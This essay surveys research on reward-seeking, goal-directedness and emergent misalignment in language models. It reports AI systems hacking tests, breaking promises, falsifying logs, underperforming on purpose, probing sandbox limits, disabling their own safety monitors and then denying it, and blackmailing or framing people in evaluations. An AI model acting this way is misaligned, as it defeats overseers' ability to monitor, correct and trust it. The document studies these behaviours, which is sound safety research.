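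A mixture of specific drives might be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. More varied training includes more tasks that those drives don't fit, and on each of these a broader motive could earn more reward. The model could also learn to do what the developers intended, although it would then earn less than the maximum wherever the score has a flaw. Training could still produce such a model, because it stops well short of the best possible policy and habits from pretraining still strongly influence behavior.

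Mallen later wrote that the original account should have been clearer about what it omits. Most importantly, it leaves out an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which Mallen thinks might turn out to be the main cause of its motives. It also leaves out many of the specific ways a motive could arise. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection on behaviour, and Mallen expects something similar in AI systems once they can share memories and stay coherent for longer, so their motives may change after training ends.

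### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research published the most direct test of reward-seeking so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A model that only follows habits shouldn't respond to this change. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

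The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. They did this instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how an AI behaves, so the model couldn't simply copy behaviour from them.

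One belief wasn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may adopt it because it assumes users like it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore made two parties disagree. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants a feature $f$ and another party wants its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the gap between the copies:

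$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy's output shows the feature, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. If a copy uses double quotes 70% of the time when the grader supposedly wants them and 30% when the other party supposedly does, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

The features were three pairs of coding styles: compact list expressions or explicit loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail. None of these choices affects whether the code is correct. The possible parties were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each of its two parties.

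To check the method, the researchers first fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had moved it towards users, but not far enough to reverse that preference.

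### What the study found

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different points in training. They came from the capabilities training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, all three styles and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

They averaged the results in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a rate $p$, because in raw percentages a style that a model already uses nearly all the time can look insensitive only because its rate has little room to rise. In log-odds, a move from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 90% to about 93%, since both multiply the odds by 1.5.

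On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. The estimated probability that it had grown was above 99.9% in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to everyone. The gap clearly grew on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others. For example, the gap between grader and users probably shrank on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

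The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

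The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate of about 87% before it read any of the documents, so the result doesn't mean that they taught it to. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. In that condition, its honesty seems to have depended on the grader.

Redwood Research supplied another test, two models that it had trained on coding tasks with unit tests until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table compares their gaps, for list expressions on short programming tasks, with those for the promise-breaking test:

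| Model | Behaviour measured | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 16 points |
| o3, late checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | List expressions | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | List expressions | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | List expressions | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | List expressions | 15 points |

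The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model's behavior depend on whether its grader prefers loops, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader. The effect on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was much smaller. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training changed this model less.

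The rise in o3 could have several other explanations. The late checkpoint's reasoning mentions the documents' contents more often, so its recall of them might be better. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the task sets this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The rise also remained when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and every checkpoint could identify the grader's preferences when asked directly.

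A more serious difficulty is that a simpler method gave a different result. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, the gap didn't grow between the early and late checkpoints, and in many comparisons it shrank. They attribute this to the late model more often raising the possibility that it is being tested, and partly to it following prompt instructions less reliably. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the rise still depends on one way of changing beliefs, which the researchers had to refine extensively before it worked. It also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks.

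The experiment is nevertheless strong evidence that a model can adjust its behaviour to what it thinks a grader rewards, and fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase this. It doesn't meet Turner's test for a reward optimiser, because no model had to choose between getting a reward and completing the task, and none tried to alter the reward signal.

### Reasoning about graders

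Models also write about their graders when no beliefs have been planted in them. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this became more common during the same part of o3's training. It uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge that the character wouldn't have. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't been trained on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also appeared on tasks where the reasoning hardly changed in length.

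Incentives affected how much the model wrote about being in an evaluation. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. It wrote about being in an evaluation more and more as training went on. This increase did not occur in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

Later alignment training had uneven effects. These are OpenAI's figures for three tests, before that training and in the released o3:

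| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

OpenAI couldn't tell whether the apparent success in the last row meant that the model had come to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight. Reasoning about oversight is rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in another sample.

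A model can also track its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was influencing its actions.

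In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. That fits reward-seeking, but an agent trying only to complete an unclear task would also benefit from knowing what counted as completing it.

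### Telling reward-seeking from habit

Evidence on whether a model seeks reward has to come from situations where habit and reward-seeking would lead to different actions. Suppose a model has been skipping difficult tests and then learns that the tests no longer affect its score. It should keep skipping them if it was acting out of habit, but a model that seeks reward should stop and put its effort into whatever does affect its score.

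A model's written reasoning can help show whether it seeks reward, but a mention of the grader isn't enough. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a user claims to be one of the model's graders, and a second model reads the reasoning the first produces before its answer. The second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to comply, and whether it raises the possibility of a test. Even a stated reason is ambiguous. A model that writes "to get a higher reward" may want the reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, may be using the phrase to mean doing well, or may be imitating how AI systems talk in stories.

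Redwood Research describes a more direct approach, the "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then decline to release it. A model that simply has a habit of writing good code has no such reason to accept. But the model may not believe the offer, and a model that wants to influence how the released model behaves would refuse to look safe. Training against models that accept could therefore leave developers with models whose aims are harder to detect.

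Sensitivity to the grader might be a habit. A model trained heavily on scored code could come to associate code with graders, and so recall facts about graders whenever it writes a program. The gap for o3 grew on tasks built around sabotage or false reports, which counts against this explanation, but those tasks also required code. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader against PEP 8, the official Python style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they haven't yet run that experiment.

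## When does carrying out instructions become pursuing a goal?

A model could ignore its grader and still pursue a goal, such as getting a program to work. In 1890 the psychologist William James explained what it means to pursue an end by comparing Romeo with iron filings. A magnet attracts the filings, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds a way round. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way, while Romeo can change his path to reach the same end.

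Much ordinary software follows fixed steps and does not adapt when one fails. Suppose a script downloads a sales file at six each morning, sorts it by date and emails it to a manager. If someone moves the file, the script stops or sends an empty table. An agent told only that the manager needs the sorted sales by nine might search for the file, find it in another folder, notice that half of the dates are in American format, and write a converter that nobody asked for before sorting the data.

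An observer can recognise the second kind of system from its behaviour. When something blocks its plan, it makes a new one to reach the same result, and it takes useful steps that weren't in its instructions. A programmer can imitate some of this by giving a script a backup folder to check, so the best test is an obstacle the programmer didn't prepare for. The difference is one of degree. A navigation app replans after every wrong turn, but it can't phone ahead to say you'll be late. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular result across varied circumstances.

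### The argument from outcome training

Because the reward depends only on the result, training strengthens any method that achieves the result, provided the model already tries that method sometimes. Michie's matchboxes showed that this isn't enough to produce a goal. To argue that training produces goals, one must therefore also show that something favours finding new methods over storing old ones.

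Variety in the training tasks could favor general habits over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 equally common kinds of task. A trick that raises the pass rate on only one kind, from 40% to 90%, adds 0.05 percentage points to the average. A habit of testing the work, reading the error and trying something else might add only 2 points on each kind, but this raises the average by 2 points, 40 times as much as the trick. With just ten kinds of task, the trick would add 5 points, more than the habit. It is uncertain how varied current training is in this sense, and Ord and Millidge both expect its benefits to stay close to the tasks that developers choose.

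An agent's ability to persist after errors matters more on longer tasks. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and any error is fatal, an agent finishes 36% of 20-step tasks and 0.6% of 100-step tasks. An agent that notices and repairs four errors in five finishes 82% of the 20-step tasks and 37% of the 100-step tasks. Recovery more than doubles the success rate on the shorter tasks and multiplies it by about 60 on the longer ones.

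The same reward that encourages guessing can also encourage too much persistence. If a system gets no more reward for stopping to report a problem than for trying and failing, it can expect more reward from carrying on, even when success is unlikely.

In 2026, OpenAI paused access to an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, because during limited internal use it had misbehaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't caught. The model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the misbehaviour to training the model not to give up, so that it kept trying to get past the limits of its sandbox just as it kept working on mathematics. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison with a model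 trained on shorter tasks.

Together, these pressures favour a system that can take almost any stated result and keep looking for a way to reach it. They give much less reason to expect that the system will prefer a particular result of its own.

### Those who welcome the change and those who fear it

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want AI to move in this direction. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data is running out as a source of new abilities and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They imagine agents that work towards goals over months or years rather than answering one question at a time. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity whether its advice was working.

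In this scheme the user still chooses the goal, and the user's feedback can change which measurements count towards the reward. Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. But they also expect that if an agent keeps learning, it will notice when people are unhappy with it and adjust, which a system with frozen weights might not do.

Bengio and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning produces goal-seeking, so they propose that developers instead build a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world from observations rather than act in it. Such a system could estimate how likely a drug is to work, but it wouldn't try to get the drug approved.

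Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most far-reaching version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that a system that reliably succeeds at hard tasks has to behave as if it wants to succeed, and that training for success strengthens whatever inside the system functions as wanting. One of their examples is a 2024 security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 had to retrieve a hidden string from a server. The server wasn't running because the testers had made a mistake. The model searched the network, found a service the testers had left open by accident, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the string.

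When the model met an obstacle that nobody had planned, it made a new plan and took a step that wasn't part of the exercise. But it was still working towards the result in its instructions, and the episode ended when it had the string. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that training will leave AI systems with strange preferences of their own, but this case isn't evidence for or against that.

### Is it the model's goal or the user's?

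Critics can accept that a model flexibly changes its methods to reach a result and still deny that it has acquired a goal. If a user asks an agent to sort the sales file, it works on sorting, and if the next user asks it to delete the file, it works on deleting. On this view, the instruction supplies the aim, and training has made the agent better at carrying out whatever instructions it gets, which now describe results instead of steps.

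Choosing a goal seems to be a separate skill from reaching one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a game that 175 people had already played. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Nobody told the players which potions to prefer. People gradually explored the potions and differed a lot from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar.

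Asking the models to reason first, or to answer as the human participants would, made little difference. Repeating a solved recipe guarantees a correct result on every turn, so a strong habit of getting things right would look like this. The study doesn't show whether outcome training produced that habit, and its main models date from 2025. But its results are evidence against the idea that a system good at reaching goals will automatically have many varied goals of its own.

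The weakness in this reply is that no instruction is complete. "Get the sorted sales to the manager by nine" doesn't specify whether the agent may use a colleague's password or wake the colleague up. The agent's training determines how it fills such gaps. Training can also teach an agent something slightly different from what was intended, as it did with the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

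Another objection is that imitation already produces goal-like behaviour. People write with purposes, so a model that predicts their text well has to reproduce the effects of those purposes on the text. Similarly, a network trained only to predict the moves of strong chess players will defend its king and try to checkmate its opponent. Bengio and colleagues accept this point. If they are right, reinforcement learning doesn't turn a system that carries out instructions into one that pursues goals, because the base model could already behave as if it had goals.

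An informal essay, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, argues against this objection that reinforcement learning is important. It imagines a model trained on the writings of rude Larry, polite Bob and clever, honest Alice. Fine-tuning on good examples makes the model answer more like Bob and Alice. If reinforcement learning did only this, the model's reasoning should stay broadly human. But under heavy training, the reasoning can become hard to read and a poor guide to what the model is doing. The essay concludes that strong reinforcement learning builds strategies that don't belong to any human character.

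DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixes languages in its reasoning, fits that description. But unreadable reasoning is only evidence that training has moved a model away from human text, not that it has given the model a goal. A calculator also works in ways that aren't human, and it has no goal. The essay leaves open how much training it takes before it is no longer accurate to describe a model as choosing between characters.

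The last objection is that an agent's goals may be temporary. In most training, an episode ends when the answer is complete, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. An agent can therefore pursue a result intensely for an hour and drop it when the hour is over. Its weights retain a disposition to pursue the next result it is given. The objection is a good reply to the claim that every capable agent must have plans for the future. It becomes weaker as tasks get longer and agents keep notes between sessions, and the kind of agent Silver and Sutton want would have a single task that lasted for years.

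### Three ways to define goal-directedness

These disagreements are hard to settle partly because "pursuing a goal" has several meanings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied it to prediction. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and ask what a good player would do. For Dennett, that is enough to justify saying the computer has the goal of winning, whatever its inner workings.

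Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in 2024. They compare two predictions of a system's behaviour. One comes from a model agent that favours actions with a higher utility $U$, a number for how well an outcome serves the supposed goal, and the other from choosing at random. For a single choice between $n$ actions, the score is

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big] - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, U(s,a)}$$

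where the average is over what the system really does, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model agent favours the goal.

Suppose food appears at random at the left or right end of a corridor. An animal that goes to the food 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. An animal that always goes left is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because knowing where the food is doesn't help to predict where the animal goes. If we suppose instead that its goal is to be at the left end, it scores the full 1 bit. Almost any fixed habit counts as directed towards some goal, so the measure is informative only if we limit the goals we consider.

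A low score can also come from lack of skill. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has. They test those abilities separately, predict how well the model would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare this with how well it actually does. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from blocks, and random stacking reaches a height of 4. One model measures and stacks blocks well enough to reach 10 but stops at 7, so it achieves half of its possible gain over random stacking. A clumsier model that can reach only 6 builds to that height and achieves all of its possible gain, so it is more goal-directed even though its tower is lower.

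Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell short of full goal-directedness, and that encouraging prompts changed this only moderately. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks. So leading models in 2025 still left some of their ability unused, which doesn't fit the idea that they pursue goals relentlessly.

Neither measure distinguishes a system that represents a result and works towards it from one that has many good habits. Making that distinction requires a third definition, under which a system pursues a goal if something inside it represents the goal and guides its choice of actions.

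### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a square grid with walls and a goal, and had it choose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

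The agent took a shortest path on every move on open floors and on 67% of moves in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the top right.

The researchers then added keys and doors. The agent picked up a key by stepping on its square and needed one to get through a locked door.

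| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that took the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two shortest paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

The first row shows a step taken for the sake of a later one, though the prompt had explained what keys and doors do. The second is odder. With no door, the key was worthless, yet the agent took it in about one run in six, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction didn't fully override the association. An agent concerned only with the stated goal would have left the key alone. (The four-point difference in success between the last two rows could be chance, since there were only about 100 runs of each.)

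Probes are small separate networks trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity. The best probe trained on this model identified about 70% of the grid's squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was imprecise about walls. A simpler probe identified only 39% of the squares, so the information was present but not easy to read.

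Another probe predicted the agent's upcoming moves from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, its accuracy was 66.5%. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore already had a rough plan several steps long. As the model reasoned, its activity carried more information about the next move and less about the map and the later moves.

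An agent that is pursuing a goal can still make a wrong move if its internal map is inaccurate. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the grid that the probe decoded from the model. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. I would put less weight on this figure than they do, because an open grid often has two correct moves out of four, and the agent's moves overall fitted the real grid (87%) better than the decoded one (82.5%).

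It also isn't clear that the agent used the map, since a probe can find information that plays no part in a decision. When the researchers altered the agent's internal activity at a single layer, at the points where the probes worked, its choices didn't change. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer, and then only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move.

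The experiment cannot show whether reinforcement learning made the model goal-directed, because Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b only after pretraining and all its later training, and had no earlier copy to compare. The map and the plans could have come from any stage. Pretraining is a serious candidate, because Kenneth Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, without any reward, forms an internal picture of the board and uses it.

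To find out whether outcome training causes goal-directedness, researchers would need to train at least two copies of one base model on the same mazes, one with worked solutions and the other with outcomes alone, to roughly the same final skill. If only the second copy replanned around new obstacles, or if its internal map influenced its moves more, outcome training would be the likely reason. Testing copies saved during training would also show whether goal-directedness rose before, after or along with the success rate.

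### How much people now delegate

Whatever the cause, people now leave far more of the method to the model. The independent evaluator METR tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs.

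The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software. A one-hour task might be to fix one fault, and the instruction can come close to describing the fix. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days. In that time a programmer makes hundreds of decisions about what to try, what to check and when to start again, and a page of instructions can cover very few of them.

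The exact time horizon is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler, reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

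Increasing an AI system's time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

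Length is also only a rough guide to how much choice a task involves. Translating a long manual takes days but requires few changes of plan. Still, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The argument from long tasks predicts better adaptation to mistakes, though the paper didn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger models or better pretraining.

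Succeeding at 50% of checkable tasks falls short of doing a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Where delegation turns into overreach

Agents sometimes fill gaps in their instructions badly. On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing an internal testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team.

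OpenAI discovered another case on 6 October. While moving a program to a new setting, a GPT-6 Astra agent disconnected it from a safety monitor so that the program would match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

OpenAI offers "benign" over-persistence as one possible explanation, meaning that the agents were trying too hard to do what they had been told. Taken literally, an alert is a message, and a program that matches the reference doesn't have a monitor. An overly literal clerk could have done the same, so the cases may show agents taking instructions too far rather than pursuing goals of their own.

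The other possibility is that the models tend to evade monitoring and the instructions gave them an excuse. The false denial and the agents' earlier reasoning about the safeguards fit this better. But agents also misreport ordinary work, such as tests they have deleted, so the denial isn't decisive. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

Some overreach may happen because an agent has lost track of a restriction, not because it has chosen to ignore it. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a safety engineering commentary, notes that OpenAI addressed the earlier trouble with its long-running model partly by training it to remember instructions better over long attempts. Forgetting can't fully explain what happened in October, though, since both agents had the safeguards in mind.

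*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection begun before the October cases, separately rates how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope and what it did to hide this. At the time, it included no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor. It is difficult to judge whether an agent acted knowingly, because a record of its actions only sometimes shows how it interpreted its instructions.

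An agent that drops parts of a program only to match a reference version should drop a safety monitor about as often as any other optional part, such as a tool that records loading times. An agent that tends to evade monitoring should drop the monitor more often, even when no instruction could justify it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. To interpret those cases, we would need to know how often agents leave out other optional parts. OpenAI is now developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

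## Does the training change conduct outside the trained task?

A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so rewarding it for good code can also change how it answers medical questions or describes its own aims. Michie's matchbox player didn't have this problem, because adding beads to one box didn't change the others.

Let $J_A$ be the average reward on a trained task, and let $B$ be how often the model does something unrelated, such as lying to a customer. A small update that raises $J_A$ changes $B$ by about

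$$\Delta B \approx \alpha\, \nabla_\theta J_A \cdot \nabla_\theta B$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The product is positive if the weight changes that raise the reward also make lying more common, and negative if they make it rarer. It is zero if the two behaviours depend on different weights.

Suppose a model's log-odds of cheating on a coding test are $c + s$ and its log-odds of padding an expense claim are $e + s$, where the shared weight $s$ acts as a general willingness to break rules. The model starts with a 5% chance of doing each. Rewarding it for cheating on code raises $c$ and $s$ equally. Once each has risen by 1, the model cheats on 28% of coding tests and pads 12.5% of expense claims, even though its training included no expense claims. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks have anything like $s$.

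A model's other abilities seem to survive reinforcement learning fairly well. *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. Models forgot more when their answers on that task had moved further from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence, and reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the base model. But a model can keep an ability and still use it differently. For example, it may still know how to fill in an honest expense claim but do so less often.

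### Selfishness learned in a game

Rewarding a model for its own payoff can teach it to exploit others or to cooperate, depending on its opponent. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Against an opponent who always cooperates, ten rounds of defecting earn 50 points and ten rounds of cooperating earn 30. Against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, ten rounds of defecting earn 14, while cooperating still earns 30.

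In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then tested it on the Dictator Game, in which one player splits a sum of money and the other has no say, and on Social Value Orientation, which measures how much weight someone gives to other people's payoffs. They also gave it a narcissism questionnaire. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than it had been before training.

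The Dictator Game and the orientation test both involve dividing payoffs, so a model's habit of picking the larger number for itself would carry over to them without any deeper change. The questionnaire is less like the trained game, but it measures how a model describes itself rather than what it does. The comparison with the untrained model also can't separate the effect of a selfish reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. Training another copy to maximise the two players' joint payoff would help separate the two effects.

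*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that, in social dilemmas, standard reinforcement learning made initially cooperative models opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial models. The researchers then adapted an algorithm that accounts for how the other players learn, to train agents that cooperate but are hard to exploit.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

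In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misconduct that develops from narrow training. Those models had learned by imitating examples, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned through reinforcement learning could have the same effect.

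Anthropic told a model about certain hacks, in invented documents added to its training text or in hints in the prompt. It then trained the model on coding tasks from its own production training in which those hacks worked. The model learned to hack. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage AI safety research and pretend to share its developers' aims, though Anthropic had not rewarded it for any of these.

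Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three countermeasures that worked for Anthropic: preventing the hacking itself, safety training with human feedback on a varied set of conversations, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the misconduct didn't spread.

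Inoculation prompting plausibly works because it gives the model permission to hack, so the model is rewarded for following instructions rather than for breaking its developers' rules. In the expense example, permission would keep the update from raising $s$.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe a related explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which narrow training selects among the personas, or characters, that a model can adopt. Text about people who cheat often describes them as dishonest in other ways too. If rewarding cheating makes the model more likely to adopt a dishonest character, it also makes the model more likely to show that character's other habits.

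### Attempts to reproduce the spread

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced Anthropic's main result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at hacks such as ending the program before any test ran. Within 24 training steps, the runs that learned to hack were hacking nearly every time.

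The researchers then checked for misconduct outside the trained task. In one test, the model learned that its company was about to install a system that could detect misalignment, and it had information it could use to blackmail someone into preventing this. In another, the model worked as a trading assistant whose role would expand if one more human manager was caught breaking the rules, and it had a chance to frame one. An automated auditor also held long conversations with the model and rated it on eight kinds of misbehaviour. Misalignment rose as hacking did. It did not rise in runs that never learned to hack, and runs with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as the runs without hacking.

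Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, because a developer may not control all of its later training. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this view. It described hacking favorably, defended the view in debates and approved of the hacks it produced. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so chance alone would put the four highest scores in the group of four less than 1% of the time.

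Judging a model by the opinions it expresses can be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that learned to hack then adopted those views. The method created a new association but did not reliably override the existing one between hacking and misconduct.

AISI's reproduction, published in March 2026, gave less consistent results. It used two OLMo 3 models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The models regularly learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the wider misconduct varied between models, runs and tests. One small OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but tried to disrupt its monitor in 4%. AISI also found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting, whereas Anthropic did, as did Jose and Stastny.

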